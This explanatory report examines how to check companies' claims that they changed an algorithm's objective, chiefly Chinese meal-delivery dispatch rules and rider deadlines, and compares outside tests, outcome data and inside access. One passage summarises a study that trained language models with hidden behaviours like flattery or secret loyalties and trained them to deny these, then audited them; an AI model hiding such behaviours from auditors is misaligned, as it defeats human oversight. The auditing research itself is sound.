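# Checking companies' claims that they changed an algorithm to protect workers, users or the public

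## What it means to change an algorithm's objective, and what would prove it

Large companies use software to make many everyday decisions. Delivery platforms use it to assign meals to riders, social networks to rank the posts in a feed, and advertising systems to choose who sees an ad for a job or a flat. Most of these systems score each option and choose the one with the best score. A system's objective is the quantity that engineers build or train it to maximize or minimize. The objective affects people who never see it, so a delivery platform that considers only delivery time will hurry its riders more than one that also considers their safety.

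Companies under pressure from regulators, courts or the press often announce that they have changed an algorithm's objective to give riders more time, make advertising fairer, make feeds healthier or stop a chatbot from flattering its users. These claims are hard to check because the company holds the code, the data and usually the only record of conditions before the change. Researchers use "audit" to mean a systematic evaluation of a system against set criteria, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) counts independent checking of developers' claims among an audit's basic purposes. Whether such a check can succeed depends on exactly what the company claims and what it lets the checker see.

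### A dispatcher with one weight

Take a dispatch system, the software that assigns orders to riders and sets the expected times. Suppose it has two plans for one order. Under plan A the food arrives in 30 minutes, but the rider has to average 28 km/h. Under plan B it arrives in 36 minutes and the rider can average 20 km/h. The system scores each plan and takes the lower score:

score = minutes + w × (required speed above 20 km/h)

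The weight w is a number that sets how much one consideration counts in the objective. Here it is the penalty, in minutes, for each km/h above 20. Reweighting means changing such numbers so that one group's interests count for more or less.

| Setting | Plan A | Plan B | System picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 30 | 36 | A |
| w = 0.5 | 34 | 36 | A |
| w = 1 | 38 | 36 | B |
| w = 1, plus one point for each minute beyond 32 | 38 | 40 | A |

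With w at 0, speed carries no penalty, so the algorithm picks the fast plan. If the company raises w to 0.5, it has changed its objective and could show the code to prove it, but the rider on this order still has to do 28 km/h. The algorithm picks the slower plan only when w passes 0.75, the point at which the penalty for 8 km/h of extra speed equals the penalty for six minutes of delay. Other orders have different thresholds, so nobody can tell from the weight alone whether 0.5 would change many decisions across a city or hardly any.

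The bottom row of the table adds a penalty for lateness. Plan B now gets a penalty of four extra points, so the system goes back to choosing plan A. This is an offsetting change, meaning a second change, announced or not, that cancels the effect of the first. It need not be meant to deceive, since a different team might add the penalty to help customers without thinking about riders. The company could still truthfully say that it had raised w, the weight on rider speed, from 0 to 1, but w would now have to exceed 1.25 for the system to choose the slower plan. The size of a weight also doesn't mean much by itself. If the company doubles both w and the value of a minute, every comparison comes out the same as before.

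Inferring the weights from decisions is even harder. Someone who watches the system pick plan A learns only that w is below 0.75, or below 1.25 if the late penalty applies. Watching more orders would narrow the range, but not always to a single value. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) studies the general problem of inferring an objective from behaviour. Two different objectives can lead to exactly the same behaviour, and then no number of observed decisions can distinguish them. The paper adds that this often does no harm, because objectives that lead to the same outcome in a given use are interchangeable for that use. For example, a rider doesn't need to know w to find out whether the app still demands 28 km/h.

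### Objectives closer to the real thing

Working dispatch systems weigh more than two considerations, across many orders at once. *Benchmarking Classical and Quantum Optimization Approaches for Rider–Order Assignment* (SAPV, Palanivel and colleagues, 2026) sets out a fuller objective to compare methods of solving it. The objective adds up four quantities, each with its own weight: the distance from rider to restaurant, the time from pickup to delivery, waiting time, and a fairness term that squares each rider's count of orders. Squaring penalizes uneven loads. Two riders with five orders each add 50 to this term, while a split of eight and two adds 68.

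The promised time, meaning the delivery deadline that the platform calculates for an order and holds the rider to, enters this formula as a soft constraint. The solver may exceed it, but each minute of lateness adds to the score. A company using such a formula could therefore ease the pressure on riders without changing any of the four weights, either by lengthening the promised time (the Chinese platform Meituan has published rules for calculating its own) or by reducing the penalty for missing it. It could also offset one change with the other, for example by lengthening the promised time but raising the penalty. A term's name can also be misleading. The waiting term combines the minutes riders wait for food with the minutes restaurants wait for riders, so a higher weight on "waiting" does not clearly favour riders.

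It is possible to write an objective that puts riders first. Weng and Yu (2021), in *Labor-right Protecting Dispatch of Meal Delivery Platforms*, observed that existing dispatch methods mostly tried to please customers or to get by with fewer riders. They turned this round. Their dispatcher makes riders' waiting at restaurants as short as it can, and the customer's interest becomes a limit that it must respect:

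minimise E[T_r], subject to E[T_o] ≤ 1/(μ − 1) + T*

Here E[T_r] is the average time a rider waits at the restaurant, and E[T_o] is the average time from an order's arrival there until a rider collects it. One order arrives per unit of time on average, and the kitchen can cook μ orders in that time, so 1/(μ − 1) is the average delay that the kitchen alone causes. T* is the further delay that customers will tolerate. The platform controls how fast it sends riders and how many can be waiting before it stops sending more.

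Their formulas show the trade-off, with both waits measured in average gaps between orders. If the platform sends riders at 1.5 times the rate of incoming orders and stops once two are waiting, riders wait 0.89 on average and orders are delayed by an extra 0.89. If it stops at four waiting riders instead, the extra delay for orders falls to 0.40, but the riders' wait rises to 2.40.

In Weng and Yu's simulations, a good choice of dispatch rate cut riders' waiting by a factor of four with customers' tolerance for delay held fixed. A platform that had never looked for that setting could therefore cut riders' waiting substantially while staying within what customers accept. After that, further cuts would make customers wait longer. Weng and Yu prove that riders' waiting cannot become negligible when customers tolerate little delay and the supply of riders is fixed. More riders or more patient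 customers loosen this limit, and data from restaurants about finished orders lets the platform serve customers faster without making riders wait longer.

Weng and Yu argue that a rider who spends less time waiting at the restaurant has more time for the road, and so less reason to speed. This is the weak point in their case, because their model has no roads and assumes that riders reach the restaurant the instant the platform summons them. Nothing in the formula prevents a platform from taking the saved minutes off the promised delivery time. A company could therefore prove that it had adopted this objective while its riders went as fast as before.

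### Four claims in one announcement

"We have changed our algorithm to protect riders" can therefore carry several claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

1. *The company changed the weights.* Proof takes the old and new code or settings, with dates. It also takes the rest of the objective, since a penalty elsewhere may cancel the change.
2. *The change runs everywhere and has lasted.* A company can try a new setting in one city for a month and describe it in the present tense. Logs of which version ran where, and when, would settle the matter; tests repeated across places and months come second.
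3. *The system's decisions changed.* This takes records of what the system chose before and after, for comparable orders.
4. *The people concerned are better off.* Only outcome data can show this, that is, records of what happened to people, such as their pay, hours or accidents.

A claim can be true even if the next one is false. Setting w to 0.5 changes the weights but not the decision on the example order. Setting w to 1 gives the rider the slower plan, but the rider gains little if the platform fills the extra time with more orders or cuts the fee per order. Outcomes can also change while the weights stay the same, as when riders slow down because of snow or earn more because a rival app has closed.

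Claims about decisions and about welfare need a baseline, which is a record of how the system behaved before the claimed change, and a comparison group of similar people or places that the change did not reach. If accidents fall by a tenth after an announcement, the drop supports the company's claim only if accidents did not fall as much in cities that kept the old system.

The same logic applies to pay laws, which provide some of the best illustrations even though they don't change dispatch weights. In January 2024 Seattle began to require delivery apps to pay a minimum for each task. An, Garin and Kovak (2025), in *Delivering Higher Pay*, used trip records from August 2023 to July 2024 to compare drivers who had worked mainly in Seattle before the law with drivers elsewhere in Washington State. Base pay per task doubled in Seattle and stayed flat in the rest of the state. But lower tips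 offset more than a third of the increase, and from the second month the busiest drivers completed fewer tasks, so their monthly earnings were no higher than before. Measuring only base pay would have missed this. These drivers also spent more unpaid time between tasks, which An and colleagues attribute largely to new drivers joining and making work scarcer for everyone.

A study by Seattle's Office of Labor Standards had a more favorable result. It found that pay had risen to $16 an hour, counting the time drivers spend on the app looking for jobs, according to KUOW's *Seattle says gig workers are earning more since 2022 minimum pay law*. This figure is hourly and the other is monthly, but that alone doesn't explain why the results differ, because An and colleagues found no sign that drivers worked fewer hours (they call this estimate somewhat imprecise). A rise in pay after a law is weak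 evidence that the law caused it, and a comparison with drivers elsewhere in the state is a better test.

Uber Eats and DoorDash made a documented offsetting change in New York City. The city began enforcing minimum pay for restaurant delivery workers on December 4, 2023, and that same week the two apps moved the option to tip from the checkout to screens that customers reached afterwards. Their average tip fell from $3.66 per delivery before the move to $0.93 a week later, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Uber Eats and DoorDash Engineered a $550 Million Pay Cut*. Tips held steady on rival apps that did not change their screens, which the department used as a comparison group. The department estimates that workers had lost $554 million in tips by June 2025. The offset was only partial, because the department also reports that workers' total pay rose by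 $1.2 billion.

The department enforces the pay rule, so it is hardly neutral, but its figures come from data that the apps must file every month, and the sudden drop on only two apps is hard to explain any other way. The department found the drop without seeing the apps' code. After a new law made the apps bring the tipping option back to checkout, the department's follow-up, *Delivery apps tried to take away workers' tips*, reported that $104 million had returned to workers since January 2026.

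Baselines also become outdated. In early 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated tests of TikTok's recommendations that other researchers had run more than three years before (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). The tests use pairs of automated accounts, one that behaves in a chosen way and one that serves as a control. Rebuilding them took about nine person-months, partly because the site had changed. The earlier tests found that following an account influenced the feed most, while the new ones found that watching a video did. But the choice of measure alone could produce completely different findings, and two tests run years apart cannot show whether TikTok changed its algorithm or its users posted different videos. Mosnar and colleagues therefore want tests that run continuously. An algorithm can also change while researchers are still measuring the baseline. Facebook's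 changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarization, according to *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026).

### What each kind of access can establish

Checkers get evidence from three main sources. An outside test uses only what any user, worker or customer can see or send to the system. Outcome data records what happened to people. Inside access is permission to examine code, weights, logs or internal experiments, or to interview staff.

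| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | How the system responds now to the cases the tester tries; with repetition, whether that lasts | The weights themselves, and every case nobody tried |
| Outcome data | Whether people's situation changed, given a baseline and a comparison group | Which change in the software, if any, was the cause |
| Inside access | Whether and when the company changed the weights, where the new version runs, and whether another change cancels it | The effect on people, unless the company kept records of it |

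Writers on AI have their own terms for levels of access, many of them from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inner workings, and white-box access opens the whole model, including the internal numbers set by training. (Engineers also call those numbers weights, but in a different sense from the dispatcher's w.) Casper and colleagues also named outside-the-box access, which covers source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the company's own evaluations. Usage has since changed. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), "grey-box" means having the logs and instructions of a running system without the model's internals.

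In January 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more than a model's inputs and outputs. As far as anyone knew, outside auditors of the leading AI models had until then worked almost entirely from these. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and any bias in those guesses carries over to the results. Such tests can show that a fault exists but cannot prove that there are none. They also cannot separate a model from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test can change the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. A weak audit may even do harm by giving the public unwarranted confidence. Casper and colleagues called fuller access "necessary but not sufficient" for rigour, because auditors can also have bad incentives.

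Cen and Alur, writing later the same year, gave more credit to testing a system from the outside. They pointed out that training with the same objective can produce many different models, depending on the data and on where training starts. An auditor who reads the objective can catch obvious errors, but has to test the finished system to learn how it behaves, just as a crash test shows things about a car that its drawings do not. They therefore made black-box access the minimum for any audit and the place to start, though they granted that it reveals nothing about a developer's intentions. Such testing is reliable only if the system tested is the one in use, and some systems behave differently when someone examines them.

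For a claimed change of objective, the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because they bear on different claims. Inside access directly shows that w went from 0 to 0.5, while sending the system test orders directly shows that the rider still has to ride at 28 km/h. The evidence an inspector needs also depends on the kind of system. A dispatcher's w may sit in a settings file where an inspector can read it. A chatbot's objective is used during training and isn't stored as such a number in the finished model, so an inspector needs the training records as well as the model.

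Later studies have tested parts of this argument. *P2NIA* (2025) supports Casper and colleagues on bias. An outside tester who does not know the mix of cases a platform handles will get a skewed estimate of how it treats people. This would happen, for example, to a tester who sent our dispatcher only short trips at quiet hours. Audits that use outcome data can also go wrong. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two systems, one predicting reoffending and the other health insurance coverage. They tested only whether results differed between groups, which is about the simplest question an auditor can ask. When they thinned out or anonymised the individual records, as companies do for privacy, the audits' error rates could rise sharply. A company can therefore earn credit for openness by handing over data in which an auditor cannot detect a real disparity.

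The evidence hardest to reconcile with Casper and colleagues' view comes from *AuditBench*, in which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours. Each model had one of 14, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and was trained further not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internals did worse than the best black-box tool and helped with only some of the models. One of these tools lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%.

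This result counts against assuming that deeper access automatically finds more, but it is weaker evidence against inside access itself. The agent was part of the problem, because it often failed to use good evidence when a tool produced it. The most successful tool had the target continue raw text outside the usual chat format. Ordinary chatbot users cannot do that, so even this "black-box" work used more access than an outside test would. Looking for an unknown fault also differs from checking whether a company changed a stated setting on a stated date, which someone with the file and its history may be able to do in an afternoon.

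Companies seldom let outsiders inspect their records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outside access to leading AI systems still depended on the developer's discretion and often stopped at inputs and outputs, with access to internals, source code and training data "highly limited". The burden of proof therefore matters. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical test, in which a default assumption stands until the evidence against it is strong enough, much like a legal presumption. If the audit assumes that nothing has changed, the company must produce its logs and its baseline to show otherwise. Assuming that the announcement is true instead leaves riders to disprove it, although they can see little beyond their own orders.

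## Meituan and Ele.me, 2020 to 2023: more time for riders

Meituan and Alibaba's Ele.me dominate food delivery in China. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) puts their joint market share at almost 98%. On 8 September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", a long investigation of how both companies had kept cutting the time they gave riders to deliver an order. The reporting took six months, according to Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants’ Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020).

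The best-known figures came from the manager of a Meituan delivery station, who had received three notices to speed up. The time limit for a three-kilometre delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. *中国外卖行业研究报告* (2023), an industry report by the Hong Kong labour-rights group China Labour Bulletin, cites an article in which Meituan's technical team presented it as an achievement that delivery times had fallen from an hour to 30 minutes between 2015 and 2018.

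Caixin described the process as a vicious cycle. A late rider risks a bad review or a pay cut, so riders speed up. The system then uses their quicker trips to set a shorter time limit for the next rider. Riders are left with little choice but to break traffic rules, a response that the English translation by Chuang (2020) calls an "inverse algorithm". A system that rewards short times and learns from past trips will produce this cycle even if nobody intends any harm.

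These figures make up most of the public baseline for judging later promises, but they are limited. The manager's time limits come from a single station. Meituan riders who went on strike in Chongqing in May 2018 complained that the time allowed for a three-kilometre order had fallen from 40 minutes to 36, according to China Labour Bulletin, while the manager's figures were 45 and 38. Limits evidently varied by place or by type of rider, and only the companies could say by how much. Shanghai police counted 325 accidents involving parcel and food couriers in the first half of 2019, with five deaths. Ele.me riders accounted for 111 of the accidents and Meituan riders for 109.

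### Eight minutes and a button

Both companies replied on 9 September, the day after the article appeared. Ele.me promised a button to let customers give their rider five or ten more minutes, and said it would not punish riders with good records for late deliveries. Hours later Meituan promised an eight-minute buffer, according to Sixth Tone's *After Viral Exposé, China’s Takeout Platforms Vow to ‘Do Better’*. Meituan also said its system would allow more time in bad weather, or stop taking orders. Riders who were late because of weather or accidents could appeal, and if the company confirmed their account, the delay would not affect their assessment or pay, as AASTOCKS's *美團(03690.HK)推五措施改進配送系統* reported.

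Eight extra minutes is a lot if riders really get them. Added to the station manager's 38 minutes, they make 46, about the same as the 2017 limit. But the pledge didn't specify the limit to which the minutes would be added, and a fixed addition doesn't stop the cycle that *Renwu* described. The manager's limit fell by seven minutes between 2017 and 2018. One more year like that would use up almost the whole buffer, and Meituan could still truthfully say it was adding eight minutes.

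Ele.me's button let customers give riders extra time but didn't change how the company calculated delivery times, which critics saw as shifting the company's responsibility onto its users. Sixth Tone quoted a commenter on Weibo, a Chinese social network, who worried that riders would probably use the extra minutes to deliver more orders instead of slowing down. That would be rational for people paid by the order, and it would cancel the safety benefit even if the company made no further changes to the software.

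### The guidance of July 2021

On 26 July 2021 seven national bodies, led by the market regulator, issued joint guidance on the treatment of food delivery workers. The other signatories included the internet regulator, the police ministry and the official trade union federation. Pekingnology's *Connecting some of the dots before Meituan sheds $60 bln in valuation* includes the Chinese text and a translation.

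Under the second of its ten points, on algorithms, platforms must not use the "strictest algorithm" (最严算法) as an assessment requirement. They should set targets such as the number of orders, punctuality and time online by methods such as "taking the middle" (算法取中), and relax delivery time limits. Xinhua's *Chinese market regulator improves protection of food delivery workers* (2021), the official English summary, uses the phrase "appropriately relaxed" for the time limits.

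The agencies defined none of these terms, and translators have read them differently. Pekingnology tentatively rendered the second phrase as "algorithm selection" and took it to mean that people step in and choose a more humane algorithm. Sheehan and Du prefer "moderate algorithm", one that balances several factors. Taken literally, the phrase seems to refer to a statistical middle, but it doesn't specify the middle of what. Suppose five riders took 22, 26, 30, 34 and 48 minutes over the same trip. The strictest target would be 22 minutes. The middle could be the median, 30, or the average, 32, and two of the five riders would miss either target. If riders then hurry to meet the target, next year's median will be lower, so a platform could take the middle every year and still keep cutting the time.

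"Appropriately" is just as vague. The agencies gave no number of minutes and no baseline date, so a platform that added one minute to a 38-minute limit could say it had complied. The third point shows that the agencies could write an exact rule, one that any rider with a clock can check. After more than four hours of continuous deliveries, the system must show a fatigue warning and send no new orders for 20 minutes.

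The enforcement arrangements were weak. An existing conference of ministries was to coordinate, local governments were to carry out the guidance, and platforms were to supervise the contractors through which many riders work. The guidance did not assign any agency to examine algorithms, require platforms to hand over code or logs, or set penalties. China Labour Bulletin notes that such guidance is not legally binding, so judges may draw on it in their reasoning but do not have to apply it.

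The agencies did want trade unions to help negotiate dispatch times, which might have given riders a way to question those times. But Asian Labour Review's *Reining in the Giants*, which draws on conversations with union officials, reports that company managers chaired local delivery unions set up around that time.

Investors still took the guidance seriously, and Meituan's shares lost more than 28% in two days. Shareholders may have worried more about paying for riders' social insurance, which the guidance also covered, than about a few extra minutes per order. On the company's next earnings call, its founder, Wang Xing, said that Meituan would adjust its dispatch and route algorithms to ease the pressure on riders (Cortese, *Meituan improves conditions for delivery riders as Q2 revenue impresses*).

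### The longest of four estimates

On 10 September 2021 Meituan explained on WeChat how it sets the promised time. Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021) summarizes the steps:

1. A machine-learning model estimates the delivery time from the details of the order and from supply and demand in the area.
2. A "city characteristic protection time" allows for the city's geography, traffic and pandemic controls.
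3. A "segment protection time" adds up how long each stage usually takes: the kitchen's preparation, the ride to the restaurant and the ride to the customer.
4. A "distance protection time" depends mainly on how far the rider has to go.

The system then takes the longest of the four:

promised time = max(model, city, segment, distance)

Accounts of this last step agree, but they all go back to Meituan. Caixin and China Labour Bulletin both describe it as the longest, Meituan repeated it to the news agency AFP, and Sheehan and Du found it in the entry that the company had to file under China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. These accounts show what Meituan says its rule is, but nobody outside the company has published a check of whether the software follows it.

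The rule does not fix the four inputs. Suppose a customer orders from a restaurant three kilometres away, and a year later Meituan recalculates every estimate from newer data.

| Estimate | First year (minutes) | Second year (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 31 | 28 |
| City | 33 | 30 |
| Segment | 17 + 9 + 12 = 38 | 17 + 7 + 9 = 33 |
| Distance | 35 | 32 |
| Promised time (the longest) | 38 | 33 |

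The system follows the published rule by using the longest estimate in both years, but the rider still loses five minutes. The segment time fell because riders had been completing the two rides faster. On the last leg, the usual speed used in the estimate rose from 15 km/h to 20 km/h. This is the cycle that *Renwu* described, now occurring within one of the protections.

Riders have some spare time because they can travel to the restaurant while the kitchen is cooking, but a slow kitchen uses it up. If the food takes 25 minutes, the rider has 13 minutes for the last three kilometres in the first year and must average about 14 km/h. In the second year, the rider has eight minutes and must average 22.5 km/h.

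Taking a maximum also means a company can raise a protection time without helping anyone. If Meituan had raised the first-year city estimate from 33 minutes to 37, it could have announced a more generous city protection time, but this rider would still have had 38 minutes.

The rule has some value, because a protection time that doesn't learn from riders' behaviour would set a minimum for the promised time, however short the model's estimate became. For example, an estimate based on distance and a fixed speed of 15 km/h would do this, and if Meituan had published the speed, anyone with a map could have checked the estimate. To judge the rule as it stands, an inspector would need a log of all four values for each order and a count of how often each was the longest. If the model's own estimate was nearly always the longest, the three protections would rarely have given riders more time.

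It is also unclear whether the rule was new. Caixin describes it as the way Meituan already set delivery times, and describes the changes as still in progress. If that is right, the longest-of-four rule may already have been in use when riders were complaining about their deadlines.

Meituan planned to give riders extra time in "abnormal scenarios" such as holiday surges, extreme weather and delays at restaurants. It also planned to replace the exact arrival time with a range, which Reuters' *Meituan to change delivery algorithm rules as China urges labour protection* (2021) describes as replacing a time "point" with a "period". Meituan had switched to ranges by January 2025, according to Zhengzhou Evening News (2025). A range gives riders more time only if it ends later than the exact time it replaces. If 12:38 becomes 12:33 to 12:43, and the system counts an order as late only after 12:43,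 the rider gains five minutes, but a range of 12:28 to 12:38 would add no time.

In November 2021 Meituan published a second explanation, this time of how it allocates orders. Allocation matters because the system can use up the time a longer deadline gives by assigning riders more orders. If each deadline grows by eight minutes and the system adds two stops of four minutes to the round, the rider has to go as fast as before. *技术进步驱动下平台企业治理模式转变及其对劳动力福利影响的研究* (Li, Zhang and Fu, 2025), a study made with the cooperation of a leading platform, describes how such a system works. It matches riders to orders mainly by their position, the orders they already carry and the risk of lateness, but also considers how well they know the area and whether the new order is on their way. The platform recommended that riders attached to a delivery station carry between 4 and 13 orders at once, though riders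 could adjust the range.

### What riders and researchers reported

Later in 2021 the AFP reporters Seow and Zhang interviewed more than a dozen riders, who said little had changed. One of them, Zhuang Zhenhua, said he got 40 to 50 minutes for an order when he started, but now got 30 minutes for the same distance of up to two kilometres. Meituan replied that it gave riders the longest of four time estimates and included a buffer.

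Both statements can be true, as the invented order shows. But Zhuang's comparison has no dates, so most of the cut may have come before the guidance. A dozen riders whom reporters happened to find can't represent millions, but their testimony counts against the idea that riders everywhere had noticed a substantial gain by then.

Chen, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers*, had far better access. One of the two big platforms, which they do not name, let them analyse records of 100,000 riders in Beijing from September to December 2021. They had also interviewed 15 of its riders in July and August. The usual deadline was about 30 minutes after the customer ordered. The system extended it to as much as an hour for riders carrying many orders, and one rider said it allowed about an extra half hour for bad weather. The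 interviewees appreciated the extra time, and their accounts are the best evidence that some of the flexibility promised in 2020 was real on at least one platform.

All 15 interviewees complained about slow kitchens. A rider could report a restaurant up to twice and get six more minutes each time, but only for that restaurant's order. When a rider had several orders to collect before setting off, one slow kitchen could make the other orders late. The interviews took place before Meituan's September post, so one of the two platforms was already giving extra time for rain and slow restaurants when Meituan announced that it was working on doing so.

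The records are less informative about deadlines than their size suggests. Typical station-based riders delivered more than 90% of their orders on time, compared with between 50% and 60% for typical crowdsourced riders, who choose their own hours and orders. Generous deadlines would produce high punctuality, but so would riders speeding to meet tight ones. The data begin in September 2021, after the guidance, so they contain no baseline. The team was bound by non-disclosure agreements and, to protect the platform's interests, published some figures only as ratios to an average. Chen and colleagues wanted to describe the work, and nothing suggests that they asked for earlier records, but a platform that could supply four months of data on 100,000 riders could presumably also have supplied the four months before the guidance.

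China Labour Bulletin's April 2023 report draws on the organization's own map of strikes, surveys by other groups, legal research and press coverage. China Labour Bulletin is an advocacy organization and its tone is hostile to the platforms, but it was careful on the main question, saying it was too early to tell whether the guidance had improved riders' conditions. It argued that an extra five or eight minutes would not fix the imbalance of power, and that the platforms could go on cutting delivery costs in less visible ways. The report includes no measurements of delivery times after 2021 to test this argument.

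China Labour Bulletin's strike map cannot fill the gap, because strikes can become rarer without riders being more content. The group recorded 57 collective actions by delivery riders in 2018 and only a few in the three years before the Asian Labour Review article. It attributes the drop to smaller cuts in pay rates, to the pandemic bringing in newcomers who were glad of any job, and to lockdowns keeping riders apart. The police had also arrested the best-known organizer, Chen Guojiang, in February 2021. A company might still present the drop as a sign that riders were content.

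Two China Labour Bulletin staff members wrote the Asian Labour Review article, so it is not a second independent opinion. It mostly discusses broader opinions on platform workers that ministries had issued earlier the same month. Its most useful argument is that Meituan and Ele.me had changed their rules only for unusual conditions such as storms, traffic jams and slow restaurants. The time allowed for ordinary orders, which had been shrinking since 2016, did not change.

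The argument is too strong if Meituan introduced the longest-of-four rule in 2021, because that rule covers every order. Later data do show that an allowance for weather alone could achieve little. Li and colleagues analysed orders from five cities between August 2023 and July 2024, and 86% of them fell in normal weather.

Li and colleagues also surveyed riders in 2024 about what they most wanted the algorithm to improve, and riders chose delivery times and order assignment. They had reason to care about being late, because 41.3% of late orders drew a complaint, compared with 0.23% of other orders. The study has no data from before 2021. Li and colleagues thank the platform for help with the analysis and writing, which makes an unflattering answer on delivery times more credible. Deadlines were still an issue in August 2026, when three platforms announced that they would stop counting time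 spent at red lights, according to Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026).

The only inside account comes from Sheehan and Du. An employee of one of the two companies told them that adjusting the delivery algorithms had become a top engineering priority. The engineers therefore probably changed something, but this doesn't establish what they changed or whether riders got more time.

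### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have used platform data to compare delivery times, traffic violations or accidents before and after the guidance. Research on riders' safety has mostly used other methods. *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China*, a review from 2026, summarizes observational studies, one-time surveys and interviews. In *From algorithmic efficiency to cascading health burdens*, a text-mining study from the same year, many riders say they would stop breaking traffic rules if they had enough time. That is plausible, but riders may also say it to excuse breaking the rules.

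A study of repeated orders could have settled the matter. Thousands of meals go from the same restaurants to the same office towers at the same hour, month after month. Researchers would compare the promised times for each of these trips from early 2020 to the end of 2022, matching for weather and for the number of other orders the rider was carrying. They would need the four estimates behind each promised time, the dates of every software version, and the rider's actual speed. A sample of one order in a thousand would be enough. Meituan delivers more than 60 million orders a day, according to *Meituan’s Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World’s Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network*, so that sample would include more than 60,000 a day.

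A comparison group is harder to find, because the guidance applied to the whole country at once. If Meituan introduced its changes city by city, the later cities could serve as a comparison group until the changes reached them. For accidents, parcel couriers are a possible substitute, since they share the streets with meal riders but have deadlines of days rather than minutes. Pandemic lockdowns also complicate the comparison, because they emptied the roads in some cities and not in others.

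Detecting a modest fall in accidents would require counts from many cities. Suppose Shanghai's 325 accidents in half a year had fallen by a tenth, to about 292. Two counts of that size can easily differ by 25 by chance, so a drop of 33 would be weak evidence of improvement. Traffic violations are much more common. In September 2018, riders for the two companies committed over half of 2,000 violations in Guangzhou, according to Sixth Tone. A fall of a tenth from 1,000 a month would be unlikely to happen by chance, though it could also reflect a change in how strictly the police enforced the rules.

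Outsiders could have done part of this without the companies' cooperation. Chen and colleagues note that the arrival time shown to customers is close to the rider's deadline. Anyone who had recorded that time daily for a fixed set of restaurants and addresses, starting in summer 2020, would have had a baseline that neither company controlled.

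## Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale since 2024: points instead of fines

The promises of 2020 and 2021 were mostly about how much time riders get. Meituan has since changed what happens when riders are late. Under the old rules, the app fined them. In 2021, one Meituan rider told Seow and Zhang that a glitch had recorded him as late and the app had immediately fined him half of his earnings.

On 26 November 2026 the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, the state-run union body, announced that 18 large platforms had signed agreements on work rules and algorithms. One result it listed was the end of deductions for lateness at Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale, the new name of Alibaba's Ele.me. But Meituan had already announced this change several times.

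### When the fines ended

Meituan first tried replacing fines in 2022, with a "service star" rating for dedicated riders, who work from a delivery station, according to Zhao (2026), in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商*. In December 2024 it started a trial for crowdsourced riders in Quanzhou, who lost points for late deliveries and gained them for punctual ones. In early 2025 this became the 安准卡, roughly a "safe and on time card", modelled on the penalty points on a Chinese driving licence. TMTPost's *Meituan to Fully Eliminate Overtime Penalties for Delivery Riders* (2025) reported that the trial spread to three more cities from March and had reached 22 by August.

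On 26 August 2025 Meituan promised to end all late fines by the end of the year. It had made much the same promise eight months earlier, according to TechNode's *Meituan addresses rider conditions with pledge to end delivery time penalties* (2024).

Meituan has given inconsistent accounts of when it finished the nationwide rollout. In October 2025 China Daily reported that the trial covered over 30 cities. In June 2026 Meituan said the rollout had become nationwide during 2025, according to Phoenix Tech's *美团推进算法治理优化* (2026). In November the head of its rider-protection team told China National Radio (*商家出餐晚了 配送超时由谁担责？*, 2026) that the rule had covered every type of rider nationwide since the third quarter of 2025, which ended before China Daily's report. Also in November, the Ningbo news service Yongpai, in *算法治理落地！* (2026), cited Meituan as saying that national coverage was recent.

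Even for dedicated riders, it is unclear when Meituan completed the reform. Meituan now says it did so in 2022, according to Ziniu News's *美团无锡年度安全骑手获8888元“不闯红灯”奖* (2026), but TechNode reported at the end of 2024 that the change covered 80 cities. Both reports can be correct only if dedicated riders worked only in those 80 cities.

Points most likely replaced fines for most crowdsourced riders in the last quarter of 2025. In a letter of 15 May 2026, Shanghai's market regulator wrote that the main platforms in the city had already dropped late deductions (*对市十六届人大四次会议第0607号代表建议的答复*, 2026). The agreement announced at Meituan in November 2026 therefore probably put an existing practice into writing. That has some value, because a signed agreement is harder for a company to go back on than a blog post. But a researcher who used November 2026 as the starting date would compare two periods that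 both had points, and would probably find no effect.

The slow rollout provides a comparison group, unlike the nationwide guidance of July 2021. For much of 2025, riders in Quanzhou had points while riders in most other cities still paid fines, but no independent study appears to have compared them.

Ele.me started later than Meituan but moved faster. In September 2025 it signed an agreement with riders to phase out late penalties, according to Sixth Tone's *Never Too Late*. China Daily named four smaller cities where a trial was running in October. By November the change covered 60 cities, and the company promised to reach all its "directly operated" cities by the end of the year, according to Yicai's *抽成降了、超时免罚了、判责有人管了* (2026). Read literally, that promise excludes cities where a partner firm runs the service.

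### What a late order costs now

Yicai also describes the points system that Taobao Flash Sale uses for crowdsourced riders, which has a base score of 70. Riders gain points for smooth deliveries without violations, and a score above 75 brings an extra reward. They lose points for conduct that harms the customer, up to two for a late order.

According to Zhao's summary of the company's public information, lateness no longer affects riders' income. That can't be quite right for a rider just above the threshold for a reward. A rider with 76 points who loses two for a late order drops to 74 and misses the reward, which lowers the rider's income if the reward is money.

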